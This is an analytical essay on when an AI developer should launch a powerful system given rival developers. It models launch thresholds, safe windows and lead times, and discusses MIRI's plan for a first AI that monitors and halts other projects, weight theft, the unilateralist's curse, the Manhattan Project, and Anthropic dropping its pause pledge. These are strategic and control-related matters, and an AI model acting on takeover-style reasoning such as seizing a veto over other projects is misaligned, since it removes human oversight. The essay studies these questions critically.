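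The paper dismayed some people who had learned about existential risk from Bostrom. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom one of the greatest influences on his own views about AI, then attacks the paper as an argument for acceleration. He finds it uncharacteristic of Bostrom to leave out future generations, whose importance Bostrom did so much to establish.

Häggström also objects that the models count people's well-being but mostly ignore what people want. He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, few would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and most would think the question was crazy. He also complains that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a launch should need the support of a solid majority of the world's population, but he does not insist that everybody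 agree, which would amount to a ban.

Häggström is right that, in one of Bostrom's tables, the best choice at a 95% risk is to launch immediately, but this applies only if safety work makes no progress. If the risk falls by even 0.1% a year, the best choice in the same table is to wait almost 17 years. It is hard to see why a company would expect no progress, so the immediate-launch result has little bearing on what a real developer should do.

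In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of doom could, more generally, stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the simple launch-or-never rule would permit a launch that was certain to kill almost 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous. A higher average life expectancy is therefore not enough to make a launch acceptable, and Bostrom does say that his analysis leaves out much that matters.

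The paper also provoked a long argument on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk. One commenter pointed out that a count of healthy years misses other things people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. He replied that concern for one's children favours a later launch while concern for one's parents favours an earlier one, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

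Another commenter compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to avoid dying. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, the commenter argued, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. The comparison is unfair, because a person-affecting view gives equal weight to everybody alive. But the argument about earlier generations is good, because every generation dies and so would have the same reason to bet the future on escaping death. Humanity would have to win all of those bets to survive.

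Bostrom answered that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful for making progress. He also said that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and care relatively little about people alive today in other countries. He said governments also spend far more on their current citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

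A third participant doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way. But people's behavior is weak evidence of how much they care. Someone who saves little for retirement may still be horrified by a plan with a one-in-five chance of killing their grandchildren.

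Häggström expects Bostrom to escape criticism by saying that he only calculated what one moral view implies. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone benefits from a bold claim but defends only a modest one. Bostrom does write that his analysis supports no particular policy, but his slogan for it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", sounds like advice, and readers may well remember it without the disclaimer.

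Bostrom writes in his introductory note on LessWrong that he originally planned to also study the timing that minimises existential risk, but set this aside for future work "which might never get done". Binder's model is the better starting point for that question. In it, a developer without a rival usually has a strong reason to wait.

### Adding a rival

Binder's model can be extended to include a rival, though this extension is an illustration and not part of Binder's work. Suppose that while the company waits, the rival may launch at any time, at a constant rate of h per year, and that its launch would carry a risk c of catastrophe. As in the earlier break-even condition, assume that the first launch determines the outcome and that a success by the rival is as good as one by the company.

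Waiting a little longer still lowers the company's risk at the rate rp, and the background hazard still costs L(1 − p). There is now another cost. At the rate h, the rival launches first and the world faces a risk of c instead of p, which costs h(c − p). The company should launch when the benefit of waiting equals the two costs:

rp = L(1 − p) + h(c − p).

Collecting the terms in p gives a new threshold:

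p = (L + hc)/(L + h + r).

When h is zero, the formula gives Binder's threshold. When h is 0.5, the rival has about a 39% chance of launching within a year and launches after two years on average. At that value of h, if the rival's risk is 40%, the background hazard is 0.1% and the company's risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 0.201/0.606, or about 33%, compared with about 1% without the rival.

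The new threshold is an average of Binder's threshold and the rival's risk, c, weighted by L + r and h respectively, so it always lies between them. If c is higher than Binder's threshold, the new threshold gets closer to c the sooner the rival is likely to launch, but it never reaches c, so no amount of time pressure can justify launching a system as dangerous as the rival's.

The table gives thresholds for a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

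| Average time until the rival launches | Own risk falls 10% a year, rival's risk 10% | Own risk falls 10% a year, rival's risk 40% | Own risk halves every year, rival's risk 10% | Own risk halves every year, rival's risk 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 10 years (h = 0.1) | 5% | 20% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 2 years (h = 0.5) | 8% | 33% | 4% | 17% |
| 6 months (h = 2) | 10% | 38% | 7% | 30% |

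The company's own risk is 20% and halves every year. If a rival with a 40% risk is on average two years from launching, the threshold is 17%, so the company should wait about three months, when its own risk will have fallen to that level. The total risk is 20% if it launches today, 19.6% if it plans to launch in three months, and 21.9% if it plans to launch in a year. The rival therefore shortens the best wait from seven years to three months, but planning to launch a few months too early or too late makes little difference to the total risk.

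A developer whose system starts at a 50% risk would need about four years to reduce it to 33%. The rival has an 86% chance of launching before then. Waiting is still right, because the world is better off if the rival launches first as long as the developer's system is the more dangerous of the two.

A dangerous rival also makes the moral disagreement over whether to count existing people or all future ones much less important. Adding the same rival to Bostrom's model gives a threshold of (m₀ − m₁ + hc)/(m₀ + h + r). If risk falls by 10% a year, this is about 36%, compared with 33% in Binder's model. Without a rival, Bostrom's threshold was 19% and Binder's was 0.9%. The thresholds are closer with a rival this near and this dangerous because the chance that it launches first outweighs both ordinary deaths and the background hazard.

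All the inputs are guesses. The background hazard barely matters once there is a rival like this, since making it ten times larger raises the 33% threshold only to 34%. Nobody has measured how quickly safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe, and a company that overestimates its own progress will wait too long. The rival's risk matters most, since raising it from 40% to 80% doubles the threshold to 66%. A company that wrongly believes its rival is that dangerous could decide to launch a system more dangerous than the rival's.

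The threshold would also be lower if the company's launch might fail to stop the rival, or if the rival would slow down on seeing the company hold back. The constant rate h is unrealistic too, because it means the rival is no closer to launching after three years than at the start. A real rival may have almost no chance of launching until its system is nearly finished, and then a very high one. A company that could foresee this should keep working on safety while the rival is far from ready, and put off deciding whether to launch until the rival is almost ready.

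## Is there a safe window for launch, and how wide is it?

The safe window opens when a developer's risk falls to its launch threshold, and it closes when a less careful rival launches. The window can be wide or narrow, and there is none if the rival launches before the developer reaches its threshold.

When a rival has a 40% risk and is on average two years from launching, the company's window opens after three months, when its own risk has fallen to 17%. If the rival launches after two years, the window lasts 21 months, and the company has time to repeat a doubtful test or show its evidence to a government. If the rival launches after four months, the window lasts one month, and a single failed test could use up all of it.

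Some developers never have a safe window for launch. The developer that starts at a 50% risk and removes a tenth of it each year needs about four years to reach its threshold. If the same rival launches after two years, this developer's system will have been more dangerous than the rival's throughout those two years.

The developer has no safe option of its own. Launching today carries a 50% risk, which is worse than the 40% risk from the rival's system if the developer waits. If the launch failed to stop the rival, the total risk would be 70%. An empty window means that the rival will be ready before the developer can launch safely. The argument for launching early also requires that the rival's system be more dangerous and that an early launch would stop it, and an empty window is not evidence of either. The developer would do better to offer the rival its safety methods or ask governments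 to stop both launches.

Bad luck can also leave the company with no window. There is a 12% chance that its rival launches within three months. If the rival launches after two months, the company will wish it had launched the day before, at a risk of 18%. With advance warning, it would have had a strong case for doing so, provided it was right about the rival and its launch would have worked. "Safe" here means only safer than waiting, since an 18% chance of existential catastrophe is not safe in any ordinary sense. If the company insisted on waiting until its risk fell to 1%, it would need more than four years, and a rival two years away would leave it no window. It might still launch at the last moment as the lesser evil, but it should not tell anyone that the launch was safe.

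### What the launch has to achieve

A launch inside the window still has to end, or at least contain, the danger from less careful projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, called this ending the "acute risk period", the time when AI could cause an existential catastrophe and people have to respond quickly.

MIRI worked backwards from a good long-term future. It thought people would make terrible mistakes if they tried to settle that future under pressure, so they would need a stable period to learn and think. Somebody would first have to end the acute risk period, probably with a new technology. MIRI expected that the most likely way to get this technology soon enough was for a careful project with a large enough lead to have an early AI carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks.

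Under this plan, MIRI wanted the first system to have only the abilities its task required, because it expected every further ability to make the system harder to control. The task would not have to include curing ageing or deciding how people should live. The window should therefore open earlier for a modest task, but perhaps not much earlier, because telling an AI to do one thing without harmful side effects doesn't define "harmful", and defining it may be much of the difficulty.

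Writing in 2017, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky expected the first system in such a launch to be too limited to defend anybody against a true superintelligence. Its operators would have to monitor every other advanced AI project and stop any that became dangerous, so in practice they would hold a veto over all powerful uses of AI. He warned that humanity could permanently lose most of its future if they used that veto badly. The launch would then have replaced one existential risk with another. Governments also seem unlikely to accept such a veto from a private company.

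The AI also needs time to complete its task after launch. If it needs two months to make a careless launch impossible, a one-month window is too short, even though the company launches first.

### How much of a lead is enough?

Yudkowsky wanted the leading project to be at least a year ahead of less cautious ones, and he rated only a two-year lead as "adequate". He expected that for a year or more, a developer would have a system it could not yet use safely for the task. During that time, anyone willing to remove the safeguards and run the system at full power could destroy the world with it. A careless project eleven months behind would therefore have a dangerous system before the careful one had a safe one. The one-year figure was his guess about the most likely scenario, and he did not base it on any measurement.

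Bostrom is more hopeful about what a short lead could achieve. In his 2026 paper he assumes that safety work goes through several phases. Before a powerful system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, so he expects moderate progress. Once it exists, they can study the system itself, run it under tight restrictions and have it help with the work. He calls the resulting gains a "safety windfall". Very rapid progress might last for weeks or months, and somewhat slower progress for about a year after that. By then researchers would have solved the easier problems, so progress would slow to roughly its pace before the system existed, and after several more years it would become very slow.

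As an invented example, suppose the company's 20% risk halves in the first three months after its system is ready, halves again over the next year, and then falls by a tenth each year. The first three months remove ten percentage points of risk, the next twelve remove five, and the three years after that remove only 1.4. If the risk instead halved once a year from the start, as in the earlier examples, the first three months would remove only about three points. Which pattern is closer to the truth therefore matters a great deal to a company with a three-month lead.

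Nobody has yet been able to check this. MIRI, by contrast, thought that making most kinds of AI safe after they were built would require delays of several years, so developers would have to choose a suitable design long before the system was finished. If MIRI was right, a company with the wrong design would gain little from the first three months of delay.

The windfall partly explains why Bostrom advises moving quickly until the system exists, since that brings the productive months sooner. From an impersonal view there is much less reason to hurry, but the months just after the system is ready may still be the best time for safety work. Hurrying might also give the company a longer lead to use later, unless its rivals hurried in response.

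Even a company with enough time may not know when its window has opened, because it cannot observe its own risk directly. Bostrom models this with a series of safety tests. The company starts without knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and runs a new test each time safety work has cut the remaining risk by a fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. A system with an 80% risk will usually fail, but one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five and one with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, so the company cannot tell from a few passes which of those two it has.

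He concludes that the developer should decide which results would justify launching and which would justify more work, and then act on the results it gets instead of fixing a launch date in advance. A company with only a month to spare will find this hard, because a failed test may leave it no time to repair the system and test it again.

### Spending the lead

Bostrom likes the idea of a front-runner using its lead to take precautions, partly because this needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become a permanent ban. A competitor that catches up may also agree to pause if the evidence of danger is clear, perhaps under some government pressure. But he expects the pause to end eventually as more developers reach the same level.

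The company's lead has to cover both safety work and the time its AI needs to complete its task. With a six-month lead, it might plan three months of safety work and allow two for the task, leaving only one month in case it had misjudged the rival's progress. If it spent all six months on safety work, it would have a better system but no time to use it before the rival launched.

The window also widens if the rival takes precautions of its own. If a rival six months behind spends two months on safety before launching, the company has eight months in total, unless the rival drops those precautions when it sees a chance to win.

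### Theft and publication

The window for a safe launch can close suddenly if someone steals the model. A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the years of work that produced it. The company's six-month lead would shrink to the time the thief needed to get the model running, and the thief could also remove its safeguards.

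This is why Yudkowsky made security one of his requirements. He considered a project's security adequate if a major government could not steal its work unnoticed without an unusual effort. He wanted all staff to pass security screening and the system to run in a guarded room with no connection to outside networks. He thought a leak to several governments would very probably end in disaster, because at least one would misjudge the danger and each would fear what the others might do. He guessed that even leaked ideas could be enough, because a project that had them might build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour.

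A long delay gives thieves more time, so poor security can become an argument for launching early. Suppose theft doubles the rate at which somebody else might launch, and a thief's launch also carries a 40% risk. The company's threshold then rises from 17% to 24%. Its own 20% risk is now below the threshold, so it should launch today. But the company could have avoided this by guarding its system better, and it would be odd for its carelessness to justify exposing everyone to a 20% risk.

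Publication narrows the window more gradually. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if every developer had the same algorithms or source code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers would then be close to the front, and the leader might be unable to pause without losing its place. He imagines a system that needs six more months of work on its controls after everything else is finished. In a close race, a team that did this work might be overtaken by a less careful one.

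Having more rivals also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of being willing to do so, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty.

Bostrom points out that making an AI safe may reduce its performance as well as delay its launch. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, for example. A developer with a large lead could accept the slower system until it found a better method of control, but one with a small lead could not. A lead of a few months may not be enough for such a slow system, even if the safety work takes no time, because a faster unsafe system could overtake it after launch.

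He does not conclude that developers should keep everything secret, because publishing safety methods can make every launch less dangerous and openness about a project's goals lets outsiders supervise it. Openness about source code also makes it less likely that a small group will control the future, which is a serious objection to MIRI's plan for a single project with a veto. Publishing code and publishing safety methods can therefore have opposite effects on the window.

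According to Yudkowsky, when researchers want to hold back an idea, somebody always objects that another group will probably publish something similar six months later. Even if they are right, a six-month delay is a good reason for a company to keep quiet when its whole lead is six months.

### How long are leads in 2026?

Measured leads are much shorter than the one Yudkowsky asked for. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares the strongest models with the best open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind, counting back to the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. The lag was six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

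Later estimates are similar. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

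The lag in hacking ability may be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in mid-2026 and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On tasks testing particular skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a leading model released four months earlier. In long simulated attacks on a company network, it was closer to one released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own measure. The two organisations used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened since the summer.

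AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. This preparation time is a small version of the safe window, and it can be shorter than the lag itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. The fixes themselves revealed the weaknesses. Defenders therefore have to deliver a repair as well as find it, and an AI launched to protect the whole world would have to do the same.

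First place changes hands faster. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the top model on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year before that, and according to Epoch AI the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

The safe window closes only when a less careful rival launches, so the seven-week lead doesn't quite measure its width. A model can lose first place to its own maker's next release, or to a company that is just as careful. Someone who worries mainly about a race between states might look instead at the gap between American and Chinese models, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. But Chinese developers aren't necessarily less careful, so this gap doesn't show when the window closes either.

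If unreleased systems had similar leads, three or four months would probably be enough for the first and most productive phase of safety work on Bostrom's schedule. That is less than the six months in his 2017 example and at most a third of Yudkowsky's minimum. The company in the earlier examples needs three months of safety work before its window opens, so it would have almost no window if a less careful rival were three months behind, and none if the rival were seven weeks behind.

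### Why released models are imperfect evidence

All these figures compare released models, and a model can be ready well before its release. Suppose a leader tests its model for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases an equally good one four months later, as soon as it is finished. The releases are four months apart, but the leader was seven months ahead. If the leader had released its model immediately and the follower had held its own back for three months, the same four-month gap would have meant a lead of one month.

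Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. A lead in unreleased systems may also last longer than a lead in released ones, provided nobody steals the weights. Followers can learn from a model once it is released, for example by training their own models on its answers.

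Past lags may also be a poor guide to the next one. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. A leader that makes a discovery others cannot easily copy could be years ahead, even though every earlier lead lasted months. Or a rival with more computing power might overtake the leader within weeks.

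Having a model's weights is also not enough to launch it at scale. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models, needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server trails the frontier by much more than four months. A small group that downloads a powerful system may therefore be unable to do much with it, but this limit matters much less if the rival is a large company or a state.

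A company deciding whether to wait would know more than these public figures show, because it can test its own unreleased system. But unless it has spies or an agreement to share information, it can compare that system only with what its rivals have released, which makes its lead look longer than it is. If a rival's public model is six months behind, but its unreleased model is three months more advanced, the company's lead is only three months, and it may already have planned a six-month delay.

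## How good are developers at judging that a rival is worse?

A company that cannot see its rival's unreleased system knows little about how dangerous that system is. Yet the argument for launching first depends on comparing the dangers of the two systems, and the people who make that comparison usually work for the company that would profit from the launch.

Karnofsky, who described the deployment problem, warned in a footnote that comparing a developer's AI with a rival's depends on facts about both systems that are hard to assess. He expected developers to lean towards thinking their own systems are safer.

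Even a moderate bias can convince a developer that it must launch before a rival. Suppose two companies' systems each carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, but each company underestimates its own risk by a third and overestimates the other's by a third. Each then thinks its own risk is 20% and its rival's is 40%, and concludes that it must launch first. In fact, neither has any reason to hurry, because its rival's launch would be no worse than its own.

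Knowing little about a rival does not necessarily bias a company in its own favour. Its staff may overlook the rival's unpublished safety work, but they also know about their own near misses and not about those the rival keeps quiet. Their motive is the bigger problem, because if they decide that the rival is just as careful as they are, they lose their best reason for a launch they have spent years preparing.

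### The unilateralist's curse

Mistakes can cause a bad launch even if nobody is biased or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want the common good, each of whom can take some action alone. Each agent makes its own estimate of the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore go ahead if just one agent overestimates its value by enough, even though the average estimate may be quite accurate.

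If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging the action worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a launch worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%.

The formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken launch would be only 10%. Real AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so the true figure for five of them probably lies between 10% and 41%. However, shared errors also make a majority vote less useful. If the five voted and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistaken launch would be under 1%, because at least three of them would have to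 be wrong at once. If they always made the same errors, the chance would be 10% with or without a vote.

Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Sensible bidders allow for this by asking what the item would be worth if their own estimate turned out to be the highest. An agent who can act without the others' agreement should do the same. In one of the paper's examples, the agents' errors are as large as the typical variation in the action's true value. If only one agent can act, it should do so whenever its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four, the threshold is one standard deviation.

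This exercise is especially awkward for a developer who wants to launch because of a rival. Its decision determines whether anyone launches only if every other developer would have held back, and in that case no reckless rival was going to launch, so its main reason for hurrying was false. If another developer would have launched anyway, its decision affects only which system goes first. The developer cannot be sure which situation it is in, but if others have finished systems and are not launching them, it should lower its estimate of the chance that one of them will go first, which strengthens the case for waiting.

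When nobody can organise a real vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining one, and acting only if most of those able to act would agree. They point out that this leaves out people who could have acquired the ability to act but didn't because they thought the action was a bad idea. Similarly, most people who think powerful AI is too dangerous to build do not run companies that build it, so agreement among the leading developers is weaker evidence for a launch than it looks. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the action would affect, which for a launch would be the whole world.

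The main objection is that unilateral action has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They concede that it is not at all clear whether their advice would have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a little extra boldness may have been useful in the past because pressure to conform was strong.

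A better answer for an AI launch is that its worst outcome is far worse than those of past decisions. If Ellsberg had been wrong, he would have done limited harm. Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for some hunting and "a touch of home", did far more harm than he foresaw, but Australia survived. Bold decisions that people survived and could evaluate afterward are a poor guide to one that might kill everyone.

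*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes a narrower objection, that people wrongly talk as if the curse applied to all agents, however they reason. This is correct, and Bostrom and colleagues agree that agents can manage the problem if they adjust for it properly. But a developer would have to make that adjustment under pressure from investors and the rival.

### The German bomb

Scientists have acted on the fear of a worse rival before. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion. As Bostrom and colleagues tell it, he first vowed to keep this to himself, then confided in colleagues when war broke out, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. They offer this as a possible case of the curse, since other physicists could have made the same disclosure and one was enough. (They credit him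 with triggering the British bomb project, though historians usually give more weight to a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in 1940.)

The same fear brought many refugee physicists into the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. The nuclear policy researcher Arjun Makhijani writes that their overarching reason for joining was to get the bomb before Germany did. Rotblat told him they never worried about a Japanese bomb but always worried about Werner Heisenberg, the Nobel laureate working for the Nazis.

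According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued research but never built an industrial programme. The Allies did not know this, and for about two years they raced a rival that was no longer trying to win. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered an intelligence mission called Alsos to find out how far the Germans had got. The New York Review of Books reports that Alsos entered Strasbourg in late 1944 and gathered evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project.

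Rotblat had begun to suspect as much at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where he worked on the bomb from early 1944. In a memoir published by the Nuclear Museum, he reasons that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, his fear that the Germans would be first was groundless. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, he explained that he stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. In November 1944 James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that intelligence showed no German work on a bomb, and Rotblat immediately asked to leave. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, he was the only wartime scientist at Los Alamos to leave for moral reasons.

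The others had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, but found new reasons to stay. According to Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), some wanted to see whether the theory was right, others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that so few people questioned the work when Germany was close to defeat and everybody knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. There was also a new rival, the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a dinner in 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Russians.

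The Allies were right that a Nazi bomb would have been worse than an American one, but they overestimated how likely Germany was to build one first. An AI developer could make the same mistake about a rival, and in the break-even condition it matters as much as misjudging how dangerous the rival's system is. Starting the bomb project was still reasonable given what the Allies knew, since even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was terrifying. Their lack of a plan for what to do if the fear proved false is harder to defend. A company that would launch only because of a rival could write down in advance what evidence about the rival would change its mind, and keep looking for it.

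Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. The Allies had a wartime intelligence mission to investigate Germany and still took two years to learn that Germany had given up on building a bomb. A company judging another company's secret work is likely to do worse.

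### Are technologies races?

People who fear losing an AI race also assume that there is a race to lose. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argues that the first countries and companies to develop electricity, cars and computers did not gain lasting power over the rest. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but every developed country now has it. Karl Benz and Henry Ford made fortunes from cars, yet Toyota and Tesla are just as important today. Computers went through a long series of small improvements, and the centre of chip manufacturing ended up in Taiwan.

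Nuclear weapons are the main exception to his general claim. He argues that they were unusual because a country either has them or does not. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had somewhat worse planes, but when it built the atomic bomb, they had nothing comparable. He thinks a short period of dominance was enough to win the Second World War.

Even this advantage lasted only four years. The United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb of its own. The history of the bomb therefore shows that coming first can decide a war, but the argument for launching an AI first requires something close to permanent control over what later owners of the technology do.

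Alexander expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, so that a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI instead of none. He makes an exception for a "fast takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a rival six months behind falls hopelessly behind overnight. But he argues that such a leap would leave nobody time to find and correct the AI's faults, and says that everyone he knows who expects one also expects disaster. Hurrying is therefore most dangerous in the scenario where being first matters most. He accuses some people of inconsistency for dismissing the danger by calling AI an ordinary technology, then refusing to slow down because losing the race would be unbearable.

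This is a good reply to anyone who holds both views, but it leaves out the cases in between. If the leader's AI sped up its own research, the lead might grow over a year or two rather than overnight. That could be slow enough for safety work and still leave the follower unable to catch up. Alexander says that if some people knew how to make AI safe and could not persuade everyone to use their method, it would be good for them to win. Still, the history of electricity and cars is a reason to ask a developer for evidence that its case is an exception, beyond the fact that it is in front.

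### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's decision to give up its pledge to pause is the clearest recent example of a developer reasoning about worse rivals. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes wording that the first version of the policy, in 2023, "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. An Anthropic employee later recommended such policies to campaigners for an AI pause in the post *RSPs are pauses done right*.

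Anthropic dropped the pledge in the 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It expects that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that making such commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports.

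Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that were unrelated to how careful its rivals were. Tests had turned out to be much less conclusive than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results arrive. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards described in the old policy for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

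Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of its scaling policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that pausing alone in the current political climate would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader of a race can propose a draw more credibly than someone who is losing. He can imagine cases where pausing alone would be right, but he does not trust anyone to define them in advance, and he fears that a rigid promise could force the company into a serious mistake.

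In a 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky says that some AI companies do not believe in the risks and some may not care. He therefore rejects the idea that all of them want to slow down and are racing only because the others are. If Anthropic slowed down, he says, these companies would think "This is awesome!" and hire the people who wanted to be at the frontier. He guesses that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly.

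He may well be right, and he is in a good position to know. He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic, because his wife co-founded the company and is its president. That does not refute his argument, but it means others need a way to check it. He has made this difficult, because he writes that at least some companies close behind the frontier would treat another company's pause as an opportunity but declines to name them.

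The old pledge created its own bias. GovAI notes that crossing a danger threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Karnofsky likewise says that the old policy distorted the company's risk assessments. Without the pledge, Anthropic is under less pressure to call its own models safe, but it has more reason to call its rivals dangerous because it can now justify a launch by comparing itself with them.

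The new policy puts some checks on this. Anthropic may argue that its systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (outside trustees who help choose the board) must all approve the decision. According to Karnofsky, the company would have to publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. But outside experts have to review such a report only if it covers extremely capable models and its public version omits important information.

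An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic would still delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably powerful model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparably powerful models can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. It makes no promise to wait if rivals are close and at least one of them may be careless. Anthropic is most likely to face this last situation, since leads are a few months long.

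Karnofsky admits that it is very hard for Anthropic to learn what safeguards its competitors have and, to a significant extent, even how capable their unreleased models are. He uses this to argue against promising to pause whenever evidence of rivals' safety is missing, because such a promise could force a pause that nobody thought was a good idea. But a company that cannot tell how careful its rivals are also lacks strong evidence about whether a pause would let a worse developer take the lead.

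Critics disagree about how much Anthropic has given up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic cannot. Commenters on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's post argued over whether the early texts had promised to pause alone. One quoted a statement that developers would delay deployment "if needed", and found it odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

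GovAI's reviewers were unhappy at first but became more positive. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to launch a model with unacceptable risks, and that a published report admitting such risks will cause much less alarm than a pause would have. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. But they doubted that the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not have kept.

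That is a fair defence of the change as a matter of honesty. It does not show that Anthropic's rivals are worse than Anthropic, or that the world would have been more dangerous if the company had kept its word. (By 26 May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.)

### Promises that depend on rivals

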